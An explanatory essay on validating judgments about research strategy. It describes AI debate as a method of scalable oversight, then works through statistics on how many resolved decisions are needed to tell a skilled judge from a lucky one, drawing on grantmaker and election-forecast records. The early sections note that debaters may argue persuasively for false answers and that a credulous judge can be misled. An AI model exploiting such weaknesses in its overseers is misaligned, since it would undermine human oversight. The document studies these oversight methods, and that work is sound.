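# Telling skill from luck in judgments about research strategy: how many resolved decisions it takes

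## What has to be validated, and what would count as skill?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot find, or even check, without help. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a human or a weaker model, decides which has the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

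One example is a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater wins by pointing out problems with the other's answer.

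Supervision is hardest for questions whose right answer nobody can look up. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, attribute much of the recent progress in AI to training on tasks that a machine can mark, such as numerical problems, formal proofs and code with test cases. Choosing a research strategy is not such a task. If a laboratory must put a team on direction A or direction B for the next two years, it will eventually learn how the chosen direction went, but it will probably never learn how the other would have gone. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call the setting of research directions "the paradigm case of a non-verifiable task". They divide it into thinking up candidate directions and evaluating them. A debate over A and B helps only with the evaluation.

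AI developers have a practical interest in validating judgments about research strategy. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, while people still mostly chose which problems to work on. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a debate-trained system that would, among other things, help developers prioritise research directions. They concede that "research taste and plans may be hard to defend deductively". A good researcher's hunch may rest on hundreds of half-remembered cases rather than on an argument that a debater could lay out. If the arguments alone cannot settle whether to trust a verdict, it is natural to ask for a track record.

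### Judge, debater, protocol, system

A good track record might be due to the judge, the debaters, or the rules of the debate, or it might depend on the particular combination of all three.

A good judge tends to pick the side that deserves to win a debate and, ideally, recognises when they cannot tell. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, so a judge who has learned little from a confusing debate can stay near 50%.

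Debaters need a different measure because their task is to win. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports debaters' Elo ratings (the rating scale used in chess) separately from the judge's accuracy, with separate ratings for arguing the true side and the false side. The gap between those two ratings matters because a debater that wins equally often from either side may be very good at arguing, but its wins don't help identify which side is right.

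The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, for how long, and how the judge decides. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain why a protocol should not be graded by how accurate its judges are. They imagine a protocol in which one model freely picks an answer and the judge simply believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so the judge would be highly accurate without checking anything. They propose instead to compare how a model scores when it argues for the true answer with how it scores when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference in logarithms is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. When the judge believes whatever it is told, both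 probabilities are 1 and the difference is correctly zero.

The whole system also has to be validated. Buhl and colleagues need separate arguments that the debaters have learned to play well, that the game rewards correct answers, that human judgments are free of large systematic errors, and that performance holds up once the system is in use. Someone choosing between A and B cares mainly about the whole system, and a record of past decisions tests it directly. But the record covers only the combination of judge and debaters that produced it. A credulous judge paired with honest debaters will do well until someone replaces the debaters, which happens routinely. Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview by April 2026. A two-year bet made on Opus 4.5's advice would resolve long after newer models had replaced it.

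### Verdict and outcome

The verdict is what the judge decides at the time, and the outcome is what later happens that shows whether the verdict was right. In most debate experiments the distinction hardly matters, because the researchers use questions with known answers and can check each verdict immediately. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts a debate about the solution to a system of equations, where anyone can see who won, with a debate about which of two immigration policies is more beneficial, and research strategy is more like the immigration debate.

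A sound verdict can have a bad outcome. If direction A had a 70% chance of success and B a 40% chance, then A was the right choice, and it will still fail three times in ten. The outcome also depends on the quality of the later work. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that when an AI agent works on a long software or research task, the result of a single run does not show whether a decision within it was good, because execution and environment also affected the result. Part of their solution is to find pairs of attempts at the same task that share a history up to some point and then diverge. They hide everything after the split, ask a model which way to go, and treat the branch that ended better as the correct answer. This works because an agent can attempt the same task many times, whereas a research team cannot go back and repeat two years of work in a different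 direction.

When outcomes aren't available, researchers often score judgments against other judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals by their agreement with experienced researchers. The model Fable 5 reached 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models' choices of a next research step with those of the original papers' authors, but explicitly does not treat the authors' choices as correct. That caution seems right, because a judge could agree perfectly with experts who are wrong about the future.

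### Skill as an edge over a baseline

Skill here means a stable advantage over a named baseline. The advantage has to carry over to new decisions of the same kind, since otherwise it only describes past results. The baseline has to be named because how good a score is depends on what it is compared with.

For a choice between two options, the simplest baseline is a coin flip. Pan and colleagues asked each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and counted only questions the model got right both times. Guessing would score 25% under this method, and their best model scored 59.7%. Trehan and Chopra used the same method, and their eight models matched the authors' choices in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs, also well above 25%. Yet the crude rule of always picking the option whose text more closely resembles the project description would have scored 80%.

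Another baseline is the base rate, which is how often a type of event happens. If seven in ten of a laboratory's projects succeed, someone who always predicts success will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the projects. Simple habits can also serve as baselines. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents propose five small experiments at a time and rank them before anyone ran them. In 38% of cases, the agents' top-ranked experiment was the one that a panel of AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% expected from random picks. The rankings did only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the agent had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

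A laboratory considering delegating decisions should mostly care about a third baseline, the people who make them now. Anthropic attempted this comparison using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour in an investigation. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice had room for improvement, and it acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. A fair test would sample human decisions regardless of how they turned out.

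Studies of debate also need a baseline for what the judge would have decided without it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore ask judges for an answer before and after the debate. They also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline when the adviser's side is assigned at random, because beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

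### Significance and power

Suppose a judge was right on seven of ten resolved two-way calls, where "resolved" means that the outcome is clear enough to score. Ten coin flips can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 120 give exactly seven correct calls, 45 give eight, 10 give nine and one gives ten, for a total of 176. So someone who flipped a coin for each call would do at least as well as this judge about 17% of the time.

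That figure is a p-value. Statisticians call a result significant if its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5%. The test here is one-sided because the question is only whether the judge does better than the coin. Seven out of ten is not significant, and neither is eight, with a p-value of 5.5%, so the judge would need nine.

A test of this kind can credit a coin-flipper with skill (a false positive) or miss skill that is there (a false negative). The 5% threshold limits only false positives. The risk of a false negative depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real edge of a given size. A common target for power is 80%. With ten calls, a judge who is right 70% of the time will get nine or more right only 15% of the time, so the test will miss that judge 85% of the time. Even a judge who is right 90% of the time will fail about one time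 in four. Failing such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a judge has no skill.

The 17% is the probability that someone who is guessing gets at least seven calls right. The probability that a judge with such a record was guessing also depends on how common skilled judges are. Suppose one judge in ten has a 70% chance of getting each call right and the rest have a 50% chance. Among 100 judges, about six or seven skilled ones and fifteen or sixteen guessers will get at least seven calls right, so most of the good records would belong to guessers.

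The choice of baseline matters just as much. If 70% of projects succeed, someone who predicts success for every project will get at least seven out of ten right about 65% of the time, so a record of seven out of ten is no evidence of skill against that baseline.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Counting right and wrong calls discards information, since a judge who favours A at 55% gets the same mark as one who favours A at 95%. The Brier score takes the stated probability into account. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*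 that the score is "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Two different virtues go into a good Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the events a judge puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (MacKay calls these reliability and resolution.) If one groups together the questions that received the same forecast, the score splits exactly:

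Brier score = f(1 − f) − discrimination + calibration error

Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, f. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and its observed frequency.

Suppose ten of twenty projects succeed. A forecaster who says 50% for all of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% for ten projects, eight of which succeed, and 20% for the other ten, two of which succeed. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has discrimination of 0.09 and so scores 0.16. A third sorts the projects identically but says 100% and 0%. The discrimination is the same, but overconfidence adds a calibration error of 0.04, so the score is 0.20. The second and third forecasters are equally useful for deciding which project to fund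 if only the ranking matters, but the third is less useful for deciding how much to stake on it.

The term f(1 − f) is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. It is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.09 for events that happen one time in ten, so a score of 0.09 would be excellent for the first kind of event but no better than stating the base rate for the second. One remedy is to report a skill score, the proportion by which a forecaster improves on the baseline. In Kanke's study, the agents also forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold set in advance. Their Brier score was 0.192, against 0.240 for the base rate, an improvement of a fifth. The improvement over a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the source paper and the descriptions of the experiments, was 0.006, too small to distinguish from zero.

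Luck also affects the scores of probability forecasts. In 2010, MacKay won a tournament among colleagues at the University of York for forecasting 64 World Cup football matches, with an average Brier score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, a convincing margin would have been about ten times as large.

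## How many research-strategy decisions get a clear result in time to be useful?

A busy laboratory makes many decisions about research, but most never become usable data, so a judge's track record builds up slowly. Perhaps nobody wrote down precisely what was supposed to happen, or the outcome is many years away. When the date arrives, the information needed to check the prediction may be missing, or people may disagree about what it shows. Even a clear result may be weak evidence about whether the choice was right, because nobody tried the rejected option.

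### Writing down something that can be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, should rely on predictions about events ten or more years away. A proper experiment would have taken at least ten years, so Muehlhauser turned to predictions from past decades, but found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

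One reason was vagueness. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others that year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that prediction could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Other predictions were specific enough to check against statistics. In 1972 forecasters expected carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and in 1977 others expected American cars to average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

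Predictions about research strategy tend to be vague, like the ones from 1964. "Direction A will prove more fruitful than direction B" has no date and no measure of fruitfulness. A laboratory could replace it with "the team will publish three papers on A by next December", but that could come true even if A is unfruitful. Muehlhauser admits that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are impossible or impractical to state precisely. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, adds that the staff who investigate grants have little time to word predictions carefully, and that some of them see little value in the exercise, partly because making a question more rigorous can make it less relevant.

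A set of questions about AI progress shows the same trade-off. Open Philanthropy commissioned them from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. That is a good rate, probably largely because the questions asked about things like benchmark scores, supercomputer performance, numbers of new papers and the market value of technology companies. But Prieto could not see how some of these measures related to AI progress. The supercomputer ranking, for instance, mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations.

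One way to keep a relevant but vague question is to name the people who will settle it. Metaculus once asked whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that a new kind of nuclear reaction gave off excess heat. It named two people to decide and a panel of three physicists to vote if they disagreed. Open Philanthropy's staff have used a simpler version, forecasting, for example, a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A laboratory could do the same for direction A. But the method can be expensive, and the forecaster has to predict the panel's judgment as well as the research. The outcome also becomes another expert opinion, although these experts would have seen what happened.

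### Waiting for the outcome

Even a precise prediction can't count toward a track record until it comes due. About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions were due within two years, and about three-quarters in under three years. Many were about milestones such as hiring staff, but the value of a line of research usually takes longer to appear.

The best-known figure comes from medicine, where people often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured such delays and found few of them comparable. According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, three studies got 17 years by measuring different but overlapping parts of the process. The figure therefore gives a rough sense of scale but is not a sound basis for setting a deadline for scoring a decision.

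*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites work by Contopoulos-Ioannidis on prominent basic-science articles with clear promise for treating or preventing disease. After 20 years, only a quarter had led to a clinical trial. For discoveries that did reach medicine, the median time to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. Most of the articles that had not led to a trial were probably failures, but some may just have been slow. A funder scoring its choices at 20 years would have to decide how to count them without being able to tell which were which.

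Citations arrive sooner than treatments, but they can also take decades. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) examines papers that go largely unnoticed for a long time and then become heavily cited. Many of them became highly influential more than 50 years after publication. A low citation count after five years therefore can't settle whether a particular paper was worth funding, although these cases are extreme and don't imply that good research is usually recognized slowly.

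The date of recognition also depends on whose recognition is measured. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delays in recognition for about 850,000 papers, using citations from other papers and, separately, citations from patents. Of the 1% of papers with the most delayed recognition in patents, only 5% were also among the 1% most delayed in the scientific literature. So a funding decision could look settled to scientists while its practical value was still unknown, or the other way round.

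None of these delays is fixed. In 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and noted that an extreme crisis makes extraordinary things possible. AI could shorten some delays too, since AI agents can carry out parts of the research. In Kanke's study, results came in soon enough to score the agents' rankings of small experiments within the same study. But choosing the next small experiment is a much smaller decision than committing a team for two years. It is less clear that AI can shorten the wait for patients to complete a trial or for other groups to build on a result. AI-run research will therefore probably produce many more resolved small decisions before it produces many more resolved strategic ones.

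Faster research could prevent some decisions from ever getting a clear result. For example, a bet on the best way to oversee one AI system design may never resolve if developers abandon that design first.

### Checking what happened

Sometimes the facts needed to check a forecast are not available when its date arrives. In 1967 forecasters expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The forecast was precise and the country has a good census, but researchers who later tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

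Those researchers worked at Bryce Space and Technology, an analysis firm that had experience scoring old forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues had earlier tested nine attributes of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), and found that only two, method and time horizon, significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons did better than long ones. The group also carried out a larger study in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, and verified 1,055.

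Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Analysts considered 761 assessable but verified only 435, or 57%. They left out the rest because they lacked time and reliable information about what had happened.

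Only eight forecasts failed the study's test for assessability, but that count understates how vague the forecasts were, because the analysts' standard was lenient. They accepted a 1964 prediction of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, even though vaccines against particular diseases had existed for decades when it was made. Only 22% of the verified forecasts needed no interpretation, while 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. Several concerned the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which no longer existed by the time of the assessment, and others used Gross National Product, a measure that had fallen out of use.

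### Settling on a score

Even when the facts are available, someone has to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

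The rule treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which Muehlhauser shows is a poor fit for many forecasts. In 1975, forecasters described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the study marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. In 1978, others expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. The study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, and the study allowed a 12-year forecast an error of only 3.6 years.

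The rule also gave timing scores to forecasts that didn't predict when something would happen. One forecast was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. The study gave many forecasts of this kind a timing error of zero, even though no event had to occur for them to be true.

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should draw major conclusions from the study, which seems right even for one of its more encouraging findings. Success rates were about the same for horizons of ten years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%), which seems to contradict Fye and colleagues. But the longer forecasts were not necessarily as precise, because the 30% rule allows a 30-year forecast to be nine years out and a ten-year forecast only three.

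Muehlhauser lists further obstacles that would remain even if every forecast had a clear result. Past forecasters seldom attached numbers to their confidence, and there was usually no baseline to show how hard their questions were. They often had little incentive to be accurate. Few studies could show why some forecasts did better than others, and it was unclear how closely any of them resembled a grantmaker's own predictions. Muehlhauser considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies the closest to an exception. A laboratory starting a record today can address the first two obstacles with little effort by writing down a probability and a baseline forecast alongside each decision.

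### What grantmakers' own records contain

Grantmakers face much the same problem as a laboratory choosing research directions, and a few have published counts of their forecasts. Open Philanthropy has the largest such record discussed here. It began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions with a probability and a date, and they later mark each prediction as true, false or not assessed. By March 2022 there were 2,850 predictions (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

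| Status in March 2022 | Predictions | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not yet due | 1,448 | 51% |
| Due, but not yet scored | 487 | 17% |
| Marked "not assessed" | 115 | 4% |
| Scored true | 382 | 13% |
| Scored false | 361 | 13% |
| Other, apparently with no end date | 57 | 2% |

After six years, 743 predictions had a usable result, which is 26% of all the predictions and 55% of those ready for scoring. Prieto explains that many overdue predictions belong to active grants, and staff usually score those predictions only when they consider renewing the grant. Others stay unscored because finding out what happened would take too much work. The missing results are therefore unlikely to be a random sample.

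The 743 scored predictions cover fewer decisions, probably between 90 and 250 grants, because each grant write-up contained between three and eight predictions. Many of the predictions are also weak evidence of whether the grant was a good idea, since a grantee can hire two postdocs on schedule and produce nothing of value. And because the same person usually writes and scores a prediction, they may unintentionally choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt.

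The average Brier score was a modest 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always forecasting 50%. (About half of the predicted events happened.) Calibration error added only 0.004 to the score, but discrimination subtracted only 0.037, so staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but weren't very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's guess that good discrimination takes research into each question, whereas staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

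Prieto also found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. Prieto suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff avoid long-range questions that look hopeless and write down only the ones that seem manageable. If so, the finding doesn't show that staff can see further ahead than most people, because the hardest questions were left out before anyone made a forecast and can't be recovered by checking the database later.

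GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, has a smaller record with a similar pattern. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that 198 (30%) of the 660 forecasts GiveWell made from 2021 to 2023 had results. GiveWell was itself responsible for some of the missing results. In January 2022, its staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By April 2023, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so they couldn't score the forecast. A laboratory could easily make the same mistake by predicting the result of an evaluation it never runs.

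An outsider has even less information. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for the results of 23 grants, many of them speculative, at least two years after the fund had made them. Sempere found too little public information to judge six of the grants, which made up 36% of the money. Sempere at first suspected that those projects had failed, but followed up on some of them and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures would have penalised the fund for work that its grantees had done but not publicised well.

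### The option nobody tried

All these records cover only projects that went ahead, but whether it was right to choose one project over another also depends on what would have happened to the rejected one. Open Philanthropy, for example, adds predictions to its database only after a grant is approved. It also acknowledges that it may never learn whether its grant caused a grantee's success.

The success rate of a judge's chosen projects depends heavily on how good the options were, so it doesn't by itself show how skilled the judge is. In the earlier example, A had a 70% chance of success and B had 40%. A judge who reliably picks options like A over options like B will see 70% of the chosen projects succeed, and so will a judge who picks at random between two options that each have a 70% chance. A third judge, who always picks the worse of two options with chances of 80% and 95%, will have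 the best record of the three, at 80%.

Trying both options would help, but only partly. If the chances in the first case are independent, A alone succeeds 42% of the time and B alone succeeds 12% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, both succeed or both fail, so a record of success and failure does not show which choice was better. Someone would have to compare how much each project achieved, which brings back the problem of vague outcomes.

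A laboratory will rarely pay for both directions. Sometimes a rival pursues the rejected one, but with different people and a different budget, so the comparison is rough. The laboratory could run small pilots of both, if early results are informative. It could also ask the judge for the probability that A will reach a stated milestone, which can be scored without trying B. Grantmakers mostly do this, and it is probably the most practical option. It tests whether the judge can predict how A will go, which is related to choosing well between A and B but is a different skill. The judge could make a matching forecast for B, conditional on the laboratory choosing it, but that forecast can't be scored if the laboratory chooses A.

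### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory makes 40 research-strategy decisions a year (all figures here are invented) and states half of them precisely enough to score. Of those 20, 40% come due within three years, which leaves eight. If 60% of those eight reach a clearly settled outcome, a year of decisions yields about five usable results.

Real records suggest that these figures are not too pessimistic. In the example, a prediction precise enough to write down has a 24% chance of a clear result within three years. Open Philanthropy had results for 26% of its predictions and GiveWell for 30%, though the comparison is loose because both records included recent predictions that had had little time to come due. The 60% is close to the 55% of due predictions that Open Philanthropy had scored. The 40% is well below the share of Open Philanthropy's predictions with horizons under three years,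 on the assumption that strategic results take longer to appear than grant milestones. The 50% is a guess and may be too high for many laboratories.

If 4.8 decisions a year eventually get a clear result, the laboratory would need a little over two years to make ten of them, then up to three more years to get the last results. After about five years, it could run the ten-call test described earlier, which has an 85% chance of failing to detect the skill of a judge who is right 70% of the time. If the laboratory replaced the judge after the first year, only about five of the ten results would come from the original judge's decisions.

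Because the percentages multiply, raising any one of them by half raises the yield by half. Stating 75% of decisions precisely would therefore bring it to 7.2 a year, as would having 60% come due within three years. Better wording is usually the easier change because the laboratory can make it immediately, provided it doesn't replace important questions with trivial ones. If the laboratory counted only decisions where someone had also pursued the rejected option, and that happened one time in four, the original yield of 4.8 would fall to 1.2. Ten such results would take more than eight years of decisions, plus the wait for the last of them to come due.

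## How many right-or-wrong results separate skill from luck?

Ten resolved decisions are usually too few to tell a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many are needed. In the simplest case, a judge picks one of two options and later turns out to be right or wrong. Suppose the judge has a fixed chance p of being right, each result is independent of the others, and someone with no skill would be right half the time.

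### Deriving the number

A guesser will be right about half the time, but rarely exactly half. Over n decisions, the guesser's share of right answers has a standard deviation (how far it typically falls from its average) of 0.5/√n. With 100 decisions that is 5 percentage points, so scores between 45% and 55% are common.

Unless n is small, the guesser's possible scores roughly follow a bell curve. A value on a bell curve falls more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average only 5% of the time, so the pass mark for a 5% test is

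0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

A skilled judge's score also varies, but around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p))/√n. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its average, the judge will pass 80% of the time if the pass mark is at

p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))/√n

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

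For a judge who is right 60% of the time, the top of the fraction is 0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235. Dividing by the edge of 0.10 gives 12.35, and squaring that gives 152.5, so the test needs 153 decisions. The pass mark is just under 57%. The table shows the same calculation for other judges, with the results converted to years at the example's rate of 4.8 usable decisions a year.

| Judge's accuracy | Edge over a coin flip | Decisions needed | Years of decisions |
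|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 5 points | 617 | 129 |
| 60% | 10 points | 153 | 32 |
| 65% | 15 points | 67 | 14 |
| 70% | 20 points | 37 | 8 |
| 75% | 25 points | 23 | 5 |
| 80% | 30 points | 15 | 3 |

The number of decisions needed depends mainly on the edge, because the top of the fraction hardly changes, from 1.24 for a 55% judge to 1.16 for an 80% judge. A good rule of thumb is to divide 1.5 by the square of the edge. Halving the edge, from a 60% judge to a 55% judge, therefore roughly quadruples the number of decisions. A smaller edge needs that many more to stand out from luck because quadrupling the decisions only halves the typical gap between a guesser's score and 50%.

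The bell curve is less reliable for short records because a judge can get 11 or 12 decisions right but not 11.5. With 15 decisions, a guesser gets at least 11 right 5.9% of the time, so the pass mark has to be 12, and an 80% judge reaches 12 only 65% of the time. An exact calculation gives 18 decisions for that judge instead of 15, though it agrees with the formula for 70% and 75% judges. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) gives exact figures for small clinical trials because the bell-curve approximation can give anomalous results. For larger samples the difference is minor. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the same formula with a correction that adds 1 divided by the edge, which would raise 153 to 163.

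With short records, an extra decision can make the test weaker. A judge who is right 75% of the time has an 80% chance of passing after 23 decisions but only a 77% chance after 24, because the pass mark rises from 16 to 17. SAS, a statistics software company, calls this a "sawtooth" pattern. A laboratory planning a small test should calculate the exact power before choosing the number of decisions.

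### What this means for a laboratory

An edge of ten percentage points would be valuable. A laboratory that had been choosing at random would make ten more right choices in every hundred, and each choice might commit a team for two years. But validating the judge would take about 32 years of decisions, plus up to three years for the last of them to resolve. Raising the yield to 7.2 decisions a year would cut the 32 years to about 21. To gather enough decisions in five years at the original rates, the laboratory would have to make about 255 strategic decisions a year instead of 40.

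An AI judge has an advantage over a human here because many laboratories can use the same model at once. Thirty-two laboratories like the one in the example would together get enough results from one year of decisions. They would have to share their records, which competitors may not want to do, and their decisions would have to be different enough to count separately.

The accuracy in the table is how often the outcome favours the judge's pick, which can be much lower than how often the judge picks the better option. Suppose again that A has a 70% chance of success and B has 40%, and that the laboratory tries both and counts only the cases where exactly one succeeds. A succeeds in 78% of those cases, so even a judge who always recognises the better option looks only 78% accurate. A judge who recognises it 75% of the time looks 64% accurate, and the test needs 79 decisions instead of 23.

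A stronger baseline also raises the number of decisions needed. For a baseline with accuracy b, the formula uses 1.645 × √(b(1 − b)) in place of 1.645 × 0.5, and p − b in place of p − 0.5. If seven in ten projects succeed, always predicting success is right 70% of the time. Showing that a judge who is right 80% of the time beats that baseline takes 119 decisions, compared with 15 against a coin flip.

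The comparison that matters most to a laboratory is between an AI judge and the people who make the decisions now. This comparison is even harder because luck affects the people's record too. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the people are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the laboratory needs about 280 decisions that both have judged, or nearly 60 years of decisions. It would need fewer if the AI and the people usually agreed, because only their disagreements help show which is better.

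### Presidential elections

Forecasters of US presidential elections have a similar problem, because they get one national result every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take a skilled forecaster to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. They made the deliberately generous assumptions that the forecaster's accuracy never changes, that the pundit has no access to the forecaster's information, and that the elections are independent of one another.

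They required a 95% chance that the forecaster has called strictly more elections correctly than the pundit. In one example, the forecaster is right 75% of the time, which matches the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight over its last four elections. After one election, this forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead (right while the pundit is wrong), a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied. Reaching the 95% threshold takes 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 85% of the time needs 12 elections, one who is right 65% of the time needs 65, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559, or 2,236 years.

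These numbers are close to those in the table (24 against 23 at 75%, and 559 against 617 at 55%), but the similarity is largely a coincidence. The power calculation uses a fixed pass mark that a guesser reaches at most 5% of the time and a skilled judge has an 80% chance of reaching. Grimmer and colleagues instead require a 95% chance that their forecaster gets ahead of a single pundit, who may be lucky or unlucky.

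Their criterion therefore limits the risk that a skilled forecaster fails to get ahead, but not the risk that an unskilled one gets ahead. After 24 elections, a second coin-flipper would be ahead of the pundit about 44% of the time, so merely being ahead is very weak evidence of skill. Giving the 75% forecaster a 95% chance of passing an ordinary test at the 5% significance level would take about 38 elections.

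Grimmer and colleagues imagined a series of presidential elections in which one candidate always has an 89% chance of winning, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A forecaster who correctly says 89% every time would need seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a pundit who always says 50%. The forecaster would need 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have the same chance of beating a rival who always says 85%.

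Counting right and wrong calls would never separate the ideal forecaster from that rival, because both favour the same candidate every time. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0016. The difference between a judge saying 85% and saying 89% would seldom matter to a laboratory, so the 2,588 years are less discouraging than they sound. The 55% and 60% judges in the table are a more serious problem, because their edges are useful but hard to detect.

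Each election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, but these add much less information than 51 separate elections would, because forecasting errors in different states tend to be correlated. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth so that its forecast was the best possible one. They then measured how many elections it would take to distinguish that forecast from its rivals. Using Brier scores for the states, it took 14 elections to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's own outdated 2016 forecast and 21 to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast. Using the average absolute error in predicted electoral votes, which decide the presidency, 1,000 elections were not enough to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s forecast.

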